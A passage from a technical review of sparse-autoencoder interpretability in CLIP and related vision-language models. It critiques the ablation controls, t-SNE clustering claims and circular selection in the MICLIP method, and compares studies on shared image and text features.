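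Removing neurons is a weak test on its own. Setting the neurons with the highest average activation in CLIP to zero lowered accuracy by 23.3 points, far more than for any other choice of neurons, but doubling their activations also lowered it by 8.1 points. These neurons may be highly active on almost every image, so that any disturbance harms the model. Shi and colleagues therefore emphasize that changing MICLIP's units can raise or lower accuracy, which is evidence that those units are not merely fragile.

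Higher accuracy on a class after doubling its features doesn't show that those features detect the class. If doubling the "kit fox" features pushed every image towards the label "kit fox", accuracy on kit foxes would rise even though the model had become no better at telling them from other animals. Counting how often other images get the label "kit fox" after the change would show whether this happens, but Shi and colleagues don't report such a count.

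### Predicted labels, images and textures

Shi and colleagues repeated the interventions with encoders trained only on images or only on predicted labels, and tested them on a second dataset of textures, whose categories the encoder hadn't seen as labels. On the textures they used only CLIP, which started at 44.8% accuracy. The results for removing SAE features were:

| Encoder trained on | ImageNet: ResNet-50 | ImageNet: ViT-B/16 | ImageNet: CLIP | Textures: CLIP |
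|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images only | −8.11 | −24.29 | −15.25 | −6.85 |
| Predicted labels only | −11.17 | −32.79 | −16.59 | −2.96 |
| Both | −10.99 | −32.04 | −17.70 | −4.98 |

Combining images with predicted labels looks more like a compromise in Shi and colleagues' results, although they conclude that it is crucial. Across all twelve ImageNet comparisons, including neurons and doubling, the encoder trained only on predicted labels was best in eight and the full method in three. On textures, the encoder trained only on images was best in all four. This pattern makes sense because the predicted labels are the same class names that researchers later use to search for units on ImageNet, but they contain few words for textures. The combination is useful to someone who needs one encoder for both kinds of concept.

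The full method's advantage over CLIP-Dissect also disappeared on textures. Doubling the features selected by MICLIP raised accuracy by 2.0 points, compared with 1.8 for those selected by CLIP-Dissect, and removing either set lowered it by 5.0 points. When the methods selected neurons instead, accuracy changed by less than one point with either method.

Shi and colleagues also intervened on SAE features in LLaVA's image encoder. They gave LLaVA all 1,000 class names and asked it to choose one, counting only exact matches as correct. Its accuracy was 11.8% before the intervention. Doubling MICLIP's features raised accuracy by 1.1 points and removing them lowered it by 1.9, while changing CLIP-Dissect's features had almost no effect. MICLIP's features therefore also affect a language model's answers. But LLaVA already got most of the images wrong, and the test provides little information about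 those, some of which LLaVA may have recognized without producing the exact name.

### Do the selected features look right?

Shi and colleagues also mapped where the selected features act in a picture. They switched off every SAE feature except the chosen five in each image patch, then displayed how strongly CLIP's class token attended to each patch. Patches with none of the five active all receive the same vector, so the maps mainly show where the features are active. For "kit fox", the maps highlighted the ears. Large ears may be enough to tell a kit fox from other animals, so features can matter for a class while representing only part of what the class name refers to.

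Thirteen people with a background in computer vision compared such maps with maps made from CLIP-Dissect's features, without knowing which method had produced which. Asked which method more consistently activated the same concept, they chose MICLIP in 100 of 130 answers (77%). That is a clear preference, though 130 answers from 13 people are weaker evidence than answers from 130 people would be. The participants judged how the maps look, so the study can't show whether the model uses the features.

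### Comparing with random units

Shi and colleagues don't report what happens when they change five random units, but the weaker methods in their table provide a partial comparison. Removing the five SAE features chosen by *Network Dissection* lowered ResNet-50's score by only 0.08 points, so the procedure itself does little harm in that model. However, these features aren't a random sample, and removing five chosen the same way in ViT-B/16 lowered its score by 4.0 points.

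Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, ran the missing comparison on a similar CLIP model. They trained an SAE with 49,152 features and found the ones most often active on images of each class. Switching these off sharply reduced accuracy, while switching off the same number of random features had little effect until the number became large. Random features are a weak control, since most are inactive on any given image and switching them off changes nothing. But switching off features that were often active across the whole dataset also had little effect, so the drop in accuracy depended on choosing features for the particular class. Lim and colleagues chose those features by activation, so the result doesn't validate a ranking by cosine.

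In *From What to How*, Dreyer and colleagues switched off CLIP's SAE features in order of estimated importance and, as a fair control, switched off active features in random order. They measured the area under the curve of the correct class's score, which is smaller when the important features are removed first. The area was about 25 for random order, 20 when they ranked features by the cosine between their output directions and the class name, and about 17 for the best methods, which also used each feature's activation. Nearness to a class name therefore helps to find influential features. These were output directions in CLIP's last layer, so MICLIP's learned embeddings could do better or worse.

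### Units outside the top five

With five features removed per class, ViT-B/16 still classified about 48% of images correctly, 60% of its original accuracy. Other units must therefore carry much of the information the model needs, or be able to replace what the five contributed. The interventions don't identify those units. Testing larger values of $\tau$, or keeping only the selected features and removing all the others, would show how much of the concept the selection covers.

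Ranking by cosine also ignores duplicates, so five near-copies of one feature could fill every place and keep out a sixth that carries different information. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) offers a way to handle this. It groups units with similar activity into a tree and works down from the whole layer towards single units. At each step it tests whether a group $C$ carries information about the correct output that the rest of the layer lacks, and continues only if

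$$p_C \cdot \frac{M}{|C|} \le \alpha,$$

where $M$ is the number of units in the layer, $|C|$ the number in the group and $\alpha$ the accepted risk of any false selection. Of two near-identical units, neither adds much to what the other provides, so both may fail the test alone, but together they can pass. So far the method's evidence comes from simulations and a model that predicts the activity of DNA sequences.

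A unit can also be missing from the top five because its concept has a different name from the class it affects. Dreyer and colleagues found such features in a version of CLIP for skin photographs, after training a melanoma classifier on its embeddings. Two of the features that contributed most to the answer "not melanoma" responded to red or pink backgrounds. When the researchers added red to the images, accuracy fell from 80.5% to 59.9% on melanomas and rose from 68.1% to 82.8% on other lesions. A search for the units closest to "melanoma" could easily miss these features, since the word doesn't refer to background colour.

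## What a cluster of localized units shows

Shi and colleagues also used localized units to study whether a model's features form meaningful groups. They picked classes from ImageNet and used WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns from the general to the specific, to sort them into four categories (mammal, non-mammal, tool and vehicle). They took the SAE features localized for these classes, embedded their decoder directions with the trained encoder, and plotted the embeddings in two dimensions with t-SNE, an algorithm designed to keep close neighbours together. In the plot, the features of each category form compact groups. They conclude that MICLIP "learns a semantically coherent feature space".

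Two of the categories are looser than their names suggest. "Non-mammal" covers birds, fish, reptiles, amphibians and invertebrates, and "tool" includes appliances, furniture and instruments. Shi and colleagues don't report the number of classes and features in the plot, the target model and layer the features come from, or the t-SNE settings and random seed. They also don't score the clustering numerically or compare it with a null, so readers can judge it only by eye.

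The conclusion follows only if the features were selected independently of the categories, the plot preserves distances in the shared space, the features cluster more than they would by chance, and the clustering comes from the target model and not from CLIP.

### Selection by name can produce clusters

Localization selects the features closest to CLIP's embedding of a class name, and that class also determines the colour of each feature's point. If CLIP places the names of similar classes close together, the features selected for them will tend to be close together too.

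The strength of this effect depends on how well the selected features match the names. Suppose every unit embedding has length 1 and consists of a part along its concept embedding $c$ and a random remainder $r$ at a right angle to it:

$$u = s\,c + \sqrt{1 - s^2}\;r.$$

Here $s$ is the unit's cosine with its concept. The remainders are independent random directions in a 512-dimensional space, so the units have nothing in common except what their concepts have in common. For two units selected for the concepts $c_1$ and $c_2$, every term that contains a remainder averages to zero, which leaves

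$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos(u_1, u_2)\big] = s^2 \cos(c_1, c_2).$$

Suppose the concept embeddings have a cosine of 0.8 within a category and 0.5 between categories. The last column of the table shows how often two units from the same category are closer together than two units from different categories. A value of 50% would mean no grouping.

| Cosine with own concept ($s$) | Expected cosine, same category | Expected cosine, different categories | Random spread | Same-category pair is closer |
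|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 91% |
| 0.7 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 99.9% |

At $s = 0.7$ the categories separate almost perfectly, although the units are random apart from their nearness to the class names. At $s = 0.3$ the difference between the two expected cosines is smaller than the random spread, so any clusters would be faint. Shi and colleagues don't report $s$ for the features in their plot. When they embedded whole images, the cosine between an image and its correct class name was roughly 0.1 to 0.5, but the best single features could score higher or lower.

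Picking several features for each class adds to the effect. Two features selected for the same class have an expected cosine of $s^2$, or 0.49 at $s = 0.7$, so five features for "kit fox" would form a small clump within the mammals. The same feature may also be selected for similar classes. If a feature has a cosine of 0.7 with "kit fox", its expected cosine with "red fox" is $0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.56$, which may also put it in the top five for "red fox". If the plot contains a point for every selection, these duplicates make the mammal group look denser than it is.

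A compact group also doesn't show whether each feature in it is coherent, which is what Shi and colleagues wanted to find out. A feature that combines "dog" and "mop" equally can still be close to "dog", so localization could select it for a dog, and its point could lie among the mammals. The "mop" component would be in the remainder, so the cluster wouldn't show it.

### Circular analysis

In 2009, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues warned neuroscientists about a similar problem called circular analysis, or double dipping. Researchers select part of their data by some criterion, then use the same data to test a claim that the selection already favours. For example, the responses of 1,000 brain cells to faces and houses might differ only by random noise. The five cells with the strongest measured preference for faces would still have an average preference nearly three standard deviations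 above zero in the recordings used to pick them. In new recordings, their average preference would be about zero.

New data solves the problem in this example. For this reason, Lu and Wang measured their face-selective neurons on a second set of images, and researchers have tested clusters of cells in monkey cortex on held-out images. New images wouldn't be enough for MICLIP, because a feature's embedding comes from its decoder direction and the trained encoder. The circularity comes from using CLIP's text embeddings both to select the features and to define which of them belong together. Dreyer and colleagues' map of ResNet50v2 avoids this because it includes every neuron in the layer, although CLIP still determines where each neuron lies.

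### What random directions can achieve

Shi and colleagues could fairly reply that selection produces strong clusters only if the layer contains features that closely match the class names, which it might not. Even the best of 10,000 random directions in 512 dimensions has a cosine of only about 0.17 with a class name. At $s = 0.17$, the expected cosines would be 0.023 within a category and 0.014 between categories, and the random spread would hide the difference. If the clusters are as clear as the plot suggests, the selected features probably match the class names much better than random directions in the shared space do. But this is a finding about individual features and their names, and the values of $s$ would show it more directly than a plot.

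Random directions in the shared space are also too weak a baseline. SAE features enter that space through the trained encoder. Its targets, CLIP's embeddings of ImageNet photographs and labels, probably occupy a small part of the space, and the encoder may send almost any direction there. Suppose its outputs spread evenly over 50 dimensions, and the class names lie in the same 50. The best of 10,000 random directions would then have a cosine of about 0.5 with a class name. Selecting the best directions would make same-category pairs closer in about 67% of comparisons, compared with 56% if the directions spread over all 512 dimensions.

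A fair null comparison therefore has to pass random directions from the target model's activation space through the trained encoder, with the same offset that MICLIP adds to real features. The random directions should also resemble real activations. One way to do this, described in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), is to draw them from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the activations, so that directions in which the activations vary a lot come up more often. If the best random directions came as close to the class names as the SAE features do, a high cosine would be evidence about the encoder and not about the features.

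To test SAEs themselves, Korznikov and colleagues trained them on activations from language models, including Gemma-2-2B, with some parts fixed at random values. In one version, they fixed only the decoder directions. They then used a method similar to localization to find a feature for a concept such as positive sentiment. They picked the one feature out of 73,728 whose average activation differed most between texts with and without the concept, and used it to detect the concept. With 225 features active at a time, the version with random decoder directions was 70% accurate, the same as a fully trained SAE, compared with 50% for guessing.

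That version's encoder was trained, so its features could still learn to fire on the right texts. But a version with a random, fixed encoder was 65% accurate. Korznikov and colleagues explain that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. Localization in a large SAE also involves searching many features for a match.

Their third version let the decoder directions move, provided they kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. A language model wrote a description of each feature and then used it to predict which texts would activate the feature. These predictions were 88% accurate, compared with 90% for a fully trained SAE. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the limit leaves a lot of room for learning. A direction that starts at a right angle to a useful one can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with it.

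MICLIP embeds a feature by its decoder direction, so the version with fixed random decoder directions would make a good control. Its features could fire on sensible images while their embeddings came from random directions. If these features formed equally clear clusters, learned directions couldn't be the reason for the clustering.

### What t-SNE preserves

To read the plot, one has to know which distances t-SNE keeps. For each point $x_i$, the algorithm turns the distances to the other points into probabilities of being its neighbour:

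$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\|x_i - x_j\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\big)}{\sum_{k \neq i}\exp\!\big(-\|x_i - x_k\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\big)}.$$

t-SNE chooses the width $\sigma_i$ for each point so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours. The user sets this number, called the perplexity, often to between 5 and 50. The algorithm then moves the points in two dimensions to make their neighbour probabilities as close as possible to the original ones.

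Because the widths adapt, t-SNE expands dense groups and shrinks sparse ones. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) gives an example with two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, which look about the same size in the t-SNE plot. A group can therefore be compact in the plot without being compact in the shared space. Gaps between groups are also unreliable. When Wattenberg and colleagues placed one pair of clusters five times as far apart as another, the plot showed this correctly at a perplexity of 50, but lower values made the clusters look equally far apart. With 200 points in each cluster instead of 50, none of the values they tried gave a good result. If the mammals lie closer to the non-mammals than to the vehicles in Shi and colleagues' plot, the same may not be true in the shared space.

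t-SNE can also make weak clusters look strong. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, trace this to the formula above. Adding a constant $C$ to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$, which cancels. The probabilities stay the same, and so does the plot.

In the selection example at $s = 0.7$, the squared distances are typically $2(1 - 0.39) = 1.22$ within a category and 1.51 between categories. Adding 10 to each gives 11.22 and 11.51, so two units from the same category are now only about 1% closer than two units from different categories. The silhouette score measures this loss. For each point it compares the average distance $a$ to its own group with the average distance $b$ to the nearest other group:

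$$\text{silhouette} = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}.$$

The score runs from −1 to 1, and values near zero mean that the groups barely separate. In the example it falls from 0.10 to 0.01, yet t-SNE would produce the same plot. Bergam and colleagues prove that even a perfectly clustered plot, with a score of 1, can come from data whose score is arbitrarily close to zero. They also made a version of a real 2,638-cell dataset in which the clusters were much weaker, and its t-SNE plot was almost indistinguishable from the original's.

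A similar problem arises if all the features share a large component, which the offset that MICLIP adds might cause. If the shared component raised the cosines in the example from 0.39 and 0.25 to 0.94 and 0.92, all distances would shrink by the same factor. The widths would shrink with them, so the plot wouldn't show that every feature points in nearly the same direction.

t-SNE can also hide outliers. Bergam and colleagues plotted 5,050 financial transactions, including 50 fraudulent ones that were far from the rest in the original data. t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the other points, while principal component analysis (PCA), which projects the data onto the directions of greatest variance, kept most of them separate. If localization selects features that all match a class poorly, t-SNE could place them in one of the groups, where they would appear to belong.

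UMAP, which Dreyer and colleagues used for their map, has similar weaknesses. Bergam and colleagues found that UMAP's plots of the real cells and the weaker version also looked much alike, although the groups changed position.

*Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) recommends the two methods for finding clusters and close neighbours, but not for judging how well colour-coded classes separate. Both methods exaggerate the distance between such classes, so PCA or another method that preserves overall distances works better. Shi and colleagues' plot is colour-coded by class. They also leave out settings, which is common. Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 papers that used t-SNE or UMAP plots for visual analysis, and nearly all omitted settings such as perplexity and the random seed.

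### Does the grouping exceed chance?

t-SNE can find clusters in pure noise. Wattenberg and colleagues gave it 500 random points in 100 dimensions, and at a perplexity of 2 the plot showed dramatic clumps. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 points at equal distances from one another and changed those distances very slightly, by about 1%. Different small changes produced strikingly different plots.

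Shi and colleagues' plot has an advantage over these examples, because t-SNE placed the points without using the categories. Clumps produced by noise would contain mixed colours. With ten features in each of the four categories, there are about $5 \times 10^{21}$ ways to assign the colours to the points, and very few of them would give each group its own colour. If the colours separate cleanly, a feature's category is almost certainly related to its position in the shared space, even if the differences in distance are small. Earlier proofs, which Bergam and colleagues cite, also guarantee that t-SNE separates clusters that are far enough apart in the original data.

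So the grouping is probably stronger than shuffled colours would give. This is a weak test, though, because selection by class name is enough to pass it. The more important comparison is with the grouping that the same procedure would produce from random directions or an untrained network.

### Does the grouping come from the target model?

A successful encoder carries over CLIP's arrangement of images and labels, whatever the target model does. Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026) do this deliberately in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, where they train a linear map from CLIP's space to a list of named concepts to preserve CLIP's similarities between images and class names. They want to explain CLIP, so its structure should carry over. But if the target model is ResNet-50, the same effect could make CLIP's categories look like ResNet-50's. Ozdemir and colleagues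 also found that putting more weight on preserving these similarities raised accuracy slightly but brought unrelated concepts into the explanations, so a closer fit to CLIP doesn't guarantee more meaningful concepts.

One way to measure the target model's contribution is to repeat the analysis on a network with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this for SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In two of the random versions, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They trained SAEs on the trained and random models, sampled 100 features from each SAE, and had a language model describe each feature and then use the description to identify which words activated the feature.

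The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, but the random networks scored lower in the smallest. When Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector, so that the network could no longer recognize the word, the scores fell nearly to chance. This suggests that the random networks' good scores came from structure in the text, which survives a pass through random weights.

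The features did differ in a way that the scores didn't reflect. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while those in the random networks still responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues argue that an average interpretability score can't establish that SAEs find what trained networks have learned, though they don't conclude that SAEs fail to find it.

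The result may not carry over fully to images. A language model with random weights still receives the identity of each word, while an image network receives only pixels, and no single pixel identifies an object. But a random image network preserves information about colour and texture, and an encoder trained on its activations could learn that green often goes with frogs and blue with ships, so some clustering would probably remain. To run this control with MICLIP, researchers would have to leave out the loss term for predicted labels, because a random network's labels are meaningless. They would also need to compare the result with a trained network whose encoder learned only from images. The difference in clustering between the two networks would estimate how much the target model's training contributes to it.

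Even if the trained network clusters much better, the SAE may not have found the features the network uses. Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data made from 3,200 known features. When every feature was equally common, a top-k SAE, the type that Shi and colleagues use, recovered 99.9% of them. When some features were common and others rare, as in real networks, it recovered 43%, nearly all of them among the most common. The three other types of SAE recovered only 7 to 9% here. A plot of SAE features may therefore leave out many rarer concepts, and some of its points may not correspond to any feature of the network.

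### A better test

A better test would choose the features without using class names or CLIP. Researchers could take a random sample of 1,000 features from a layer and find the 50 held-out ImageNet photographs that activate each one most. A feature would count as "mammal" if at least 40 of its photographs were mammals according to human-made labels, and the same rule would apply to the other categories. Features that fit no category would count as mixed. Researchers would need to report how many features were mixed, because if 90% were, a plot of the other 10% would make the layer look much more coherent than it is.

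The researchers would then measure the clustering in all 512 dimensions, for example as the average cosine within categories minus the average between them:

$$D = \overline{\cos}_{\text{within}} - \overline{\cos}_{\text{between}}.$$

They could also report silhouette scores. To test $D$ against chance, they would shuffle the category labels among the features many times and recompute it. If $b$ of 9,999 shuffles gave a value at least as high as the real one, the probability of such a result by chance would be

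$$p = \frac{1 + b}{10{,}000}.$$

Near-copies of a feature aren't independent, so counting them separately would make the evidence look stronger than it is. The researchers could merge the copies before the test, or move them together in each shuffle.

A low $p$ would show that features with similar top images get similar embeddings, but not that the network had to learn anything for this to happen. The researchers would therefore repeat the measurement with random directions passed through the trained encoder, with an SAE whose decoder directions are random and fixed, and with a random network that has its own SAE and encoder. If $D$ were 0.15 for the real features, 0.12 for the random directions and 0.10 for the random network, most of the clustering wouldn't depend on the learned features, whereas most of it would if the controls all gave values near 0.02.

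Another check would work even for the features that Shi and colleagues have already selected. For each feature, they could remove the part of its embedding that lies along the class name and keep the remainder:

$$r = \frac{u - s\,c}{\sqrt{1 - s^2}}.$$

In the selection example the remainders are random, so their expected cosine is zero both within and between categories. If the remainders of two mammal features were more alike than those of a mammal feature and a vehicle feature, nearness to the class names couldn't explain all the clustering. The encoder could also make the remainders similar, so this check needs the same comparisons with random directions and random networks.

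## Structure among features learned inside CLIP's own space

The decoder directions of an SAE trained on CLIP's final embeddings already lie in the shared space. Researchers can therefore use these features to study how CLIP arranges concepts, although their findings also depend on how they train the SAE.

### Dictionaries trained on CLIP's embeddings

Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, name each feature by comparing its decoder direction with CLIP's text embeddings of a list of words and taking the closest. Their Matryoshka SAE, named after nested Russian dolls, changes how the features are learned. An ordinary top-k SAE uses the same number of features for a photograph of a blank wall as for one of a crowded street. The Matryoshka version reconstructs every embedding several times, with a limit on active features that doubles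 each time, and adds up the errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i} \alpha_i\,\|x - \hat{x}_i\|^2.$$

Here $\hat{x}_i$ uses only the $k_i$ highest-scoring features, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight on that reconstruction. The highest-scoring features have to give a rough reconstruction by themselves, and the rest refine it. After training, Zaigrajew and colleagues drop the limit and keep every feature with a positive score.

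On ImageNet embeddings, the version that gives more weight to small limits left 0.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 17.2% for an ordinary top-k SAE with $k = 64$ and 1.1% with $k = 256$. But about 17% of its features were active on a typical image, which is more than a thousand in a dictionary of 6,144 and far too many to read as a description. Zaigrajew and colleagues verified just over 120 named concepts, though their smallest dictionary had 4,096 features. The other features may represent things missing from the word list, or nothing a person would call a concept.

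*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik et al., 2025) compares sparse autoencoder features with CLIP's own neurons. It scores each unit's monosemanticity as the average cosine similarity between the DINOv2 embeddings of pairs of images, weighted by how strongly both images activate the unit. Because the embeddings come from DINOv2, the score doesn't depend on what CLIP treats as similar. When people chose which of two units had the more focused set of images, the majority agreed with the score in 82.8% of cases. Agreement was 56.6% when the two units' scores were close and 100% when they were furthest apart.

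In CLIP's final layer, the best neuron scored 0.01, and the best feature of an SAE with the same number of units scored 0.82. This gap exaggerates the difference because the score rescales each unit's activations to run from 0 to 1. A neuron has few values near its minimum, so ordinary images still get substantial weight and the score approaches the average similarity of all images. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of about 0.01 for DINOv2. The comparison therefore shows that SAE features are inactive on most images, but it gives little evidence about whether the images that activate a neuron most strongly share a theme.

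### Building sparsity into CLIP

Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse CLIP*, train CLIP itself to produce sparse embeddings instead of using an SAE. They set negative outputs to zero and widen the output from 768 numbers to 55,296. In small trials they needed both changes, because zeroing alone lowered accuracy and widening alone left every coordinate active. In the full-size model, an average of about 365 coordinates (0.66%) were active.

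The contrastive loss pushes these coordinates to respond to both images and texts. The dot product of an image vector $u$ and a text vector $v$ is $\sum_i u_i v_i$, and here no term can be negative. A coordinate that is active only for images adds nothing to this sum, but it lengthens the image's vector and so lowers its cosine with the right caption. An SAE's reconstruction loss does not penalize features for responding to only one kind of input. Qin and colleagues report that their model keeps features that respond to both kinds, whereas most features of SAEs trained on CLIP respond to only one.

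The sparse model was about as accurate at classification as an ordinary CLIP trained for comparison. It averaged 75.6% over six general tests, against 75.1% for the ordinary CLIP, although it was 0.9 points behind on ImageNet. It was worse at matching photographs with captions, ranking the right caption first 59.9% of the time, against 62.7% for the ordinary CLIP. Qin and colleagues suspect that it mainly captures the main subject of a picture, while captions often mention several things.

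They compared interpretability using clarity, the measure from SemanticLens. On ImageNet, the less sparse of their two models scored 0.549, two public SAEs scored 0.519 and 0.521, and the dataset baseline was 0.485. The public SAEs were trained on other CLIP models, so part of this advantage may come from the underlying model.

Sparse CLIP's features can't be mapped by the angles between them, because the features are the axes of the new shared space. Those angles are as uninformative as the angles between neurons in activation space. To see that a feature for dogs is related to one for wolves, a researcher has to compare the images and texts that activate them.

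### Separate directions for images and texts

A word is a good label for a visual feature only if CLIP represents the concept in roughly the same direction for images and texts. Ordinary SAEs suggest that it often doesn't. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained SAEs on 600,000 embeddings of captioned photographs from CLIP and three other vision-language models. For each feature, they computed the share of its average activation that came from images:

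$$\text{modality score}_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}[z_i]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}[z_i] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{texts}}[z_i]}.$$

Most features scored close to 0 or 1, so they fired almost exclusively for texts or for images. Features with scores in between accounted for very little of the total activation.

The directions of many of these features barely separated images from texts. Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute this to the way an SAE selects features, which can make a feature's activations specific to images even when its direction is not. Suppose a surfboard feature scores 0.20 on both a photograph and its caption. If the lowest score that survives selection is 0.15 for the photograph and 0.25 for the caption, the feature is active only for the photograph. The two embeddings contain equal amounts of the feature's direction, and the difference in activation comes from competition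 with other features.

Papadimitriou and colleagues also looked for pairs of features that connect the two kinds of input. If $d_i$ and $d_j$ are decoder directions, their Bridge Score is

$$B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[z_i^{\text{image}}\, z_j^{\text{text}}\big]\;(d_i \cdot d_j),$$

where the average runs over matching photographs and captions. A high score requires two features that fire on matching pairs and point in similar directions. The image feature for surfboards, for example, has strong links to several text features for related descriptions.

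The average in the Bridge Score includes information that a plot of directions leaves out. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) uses a similar product for features within one SAE. Suppose two features have a cosine of 0.6 but are active together on one input in 10,000, while another two have a cosine of 0.1 and are active together on one input in ten. If every active feature has an activation of 1, the products are 0.00006 and 0.01. The first pair looks closer on a map but rarely interacts. The paper's experiments used SAEs trained on a language model and on images of handwritten digits, but the arithmetic applies to any SAE.

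Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, measured how far apart the image and text directions for a concept are. They trained one SAE on image embeddings and another on text embeddings, then paired features that tended to fire on matching photographs and captions. Even when two features' activations had a correlation of at least 0.8, their directions usually differed clearly. Such features might still represent different concepts that occur together, so Lee and colleagues also used human-written object labels. For each of 65 categories, they chose the image feature and the text feature that best distinguished it. The average cosine between the two features' directions was 0.49, an angle of about 61 degrees.

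Some of that angle could come from training, since two SAEs learn somewhat different directions even from the same data. But image and text features were further apart than features from two image SAEs or two text SAEs. Still, a cosine of 0.49 is far higher than chance would give in a space with hundreds of dimensions, so the word for an object is a usable guide to its image feature. A feature for something else can lie closer to the word, though.

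These angles would explain why an SAE trained on both kinds of input learns separate features. Suppose a concept has image direction $\phi$ and text direction $\psi$, both of length 1, with cosine $\rho$. If the SAE has to use one feature for both, the best direction lies halfway between them. The squared error for either input is then

$$\frac{1 - \rho}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[z^2],$$

where $z$ is the strength of the concept. At $\rho = 0.49$, the shared feature misses 26% of the concept's squared contribution. Two features would miss nothing, so an SAE with enough room reconstructs better by splitting the concept.

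### Are shared features real or a compromise?

Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, argue that ordinary SAEs hide shared features that CLIP does have. They assume that a truly shared concept has the same average squared activation on images as on texts. To favour such features, they add a small term to the SAE's loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} - \beta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{n=1}^{b} z_n^{\text{image}}\cdot z_n^{\text{text}}.$$

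The unit-length codes $z_n^{\text{image}}$ and $z_n^{\text{text}}$ represent a matching image and text, $b$ is the number of pairs in the batch, and $\beta$ is about 0.0001. The loss is lower when an image and its text activate the same features.

Dhimoïla and colleagues trained SAEs with and without this term on a million embeddings from each of six models. For the smaller of two CLIP models, adding the term lowered the share of variance reconstructed only from 0.859 to 0.837. The ratio of image-text agreement carried by shared features to that carried by single-modality features rose from 0.33 to 4.23. They say this ratio rose more than tenfold across models, but in the other five it rose between 1.6-fold and 3.9-fold.

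Removing all single-modality features from the embeddings nearly eliminated the modality gap, and retrieval mostly worked as before. The researchers conclude that features shared by images and texts carry all the agreement between them. That fits five of the models, where recall changed by at most 0.021. In the smaller CLIP model it changed by 0.125, so the removed features probably carried some useful information.

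Lee and colleagues object that a penalty of this kind can merge two different directions into one. If the image and text directions have a cosine of 0.49 with each other, the direction halfway between them has a cosine of 0.86 with each. A feature with this direction would fire for both images and text and count as shared, although CLIP never uses exactly that direction for either. Dhimoïla and colleagues had tested for invented features on artificial data. When the image and text directions of a shared concept differed, SAEs with and without the penalty recovered them equally well. When the directions were identical, the SAE without the penalty did much worse.

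The good reconstruction on real embeddings doesn't rule out merging. Dhimoïla and colleagues found that a few single-modality features account for a disproportionate share of the activation, so a worse fit for shared concepts might barely affect the overall reconstruction.

Lee and colleagues prefer to train separate SAEs and match their features afterwards, one to one, by how often they fire on the same image-caption pairs. Matching only renumbers the features and leaves their directions alone. They tested the sparse codes from CLIP on retrieval and classification:

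| Method | Reconstruction error | Right caption ranked first | Right image ranked first | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE for both | 0.090 | 6.1% | 3.4% | 15.7% |
| One SAE, equal-energy penalty | 0.091 | 4.7% | 2.7% | 13.0% |
| One SAE, group-sparse penalty | 0.105 | 7.1% | 4.3% | 26.6% |
| Separate SAEs, unmatched | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Separate SAEs, matched | 0.089 | 16.0% | 11.4% | 25.1% |

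The equal-energy penalty comes from Dhimoïla and colleagues, and the group-sparse penalty also encourages an image and its caption to use the same features. Separate SAEs did best at retrieval by a wide margin, but the right caption still came first only 16% of the time, whereas Qin and colleagues measured 56.4% for the full embeddings of a larger CLIP model. One-to-one matching of sparse features loses much of CLIP's information about which captions fit which images.

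The results for the equal-energy penalty don't refute Dhimoïla and colleagues, because the two groups used different SAEs. Dhimoïla's team used matching pursuit, which picks one feature at a time and subtracts its contribution before picking the next, while Lee's team kept the $k$ highest scores. A direct test would be to take a feature that fires for both photographs and captions of dogs and subtract its contribution from each. If the feature is a compromise, the remainders for the photographs and the captions should point in opposite directions, even after correcting for the general difference between photographs and captions.

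Both groups could also be right, but about different concepts. Lee and colleagues suggest that contrastive training pushes the image and text directions for common concepts together more strongly than those for rare ones. Images and texts might then have nearly the same direction for "dog" but quite different directions for "yak".

In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) trained one SAE on the image patches and words inside a different kind of model, Qwen2.5-VL, which is a language model that accepts images. An ordinary SAE there might learn a feature for park benches that also fires on the surrounding grass. To prevent this, they grouped patches that lie close together and attend to each other, then added two penalties.

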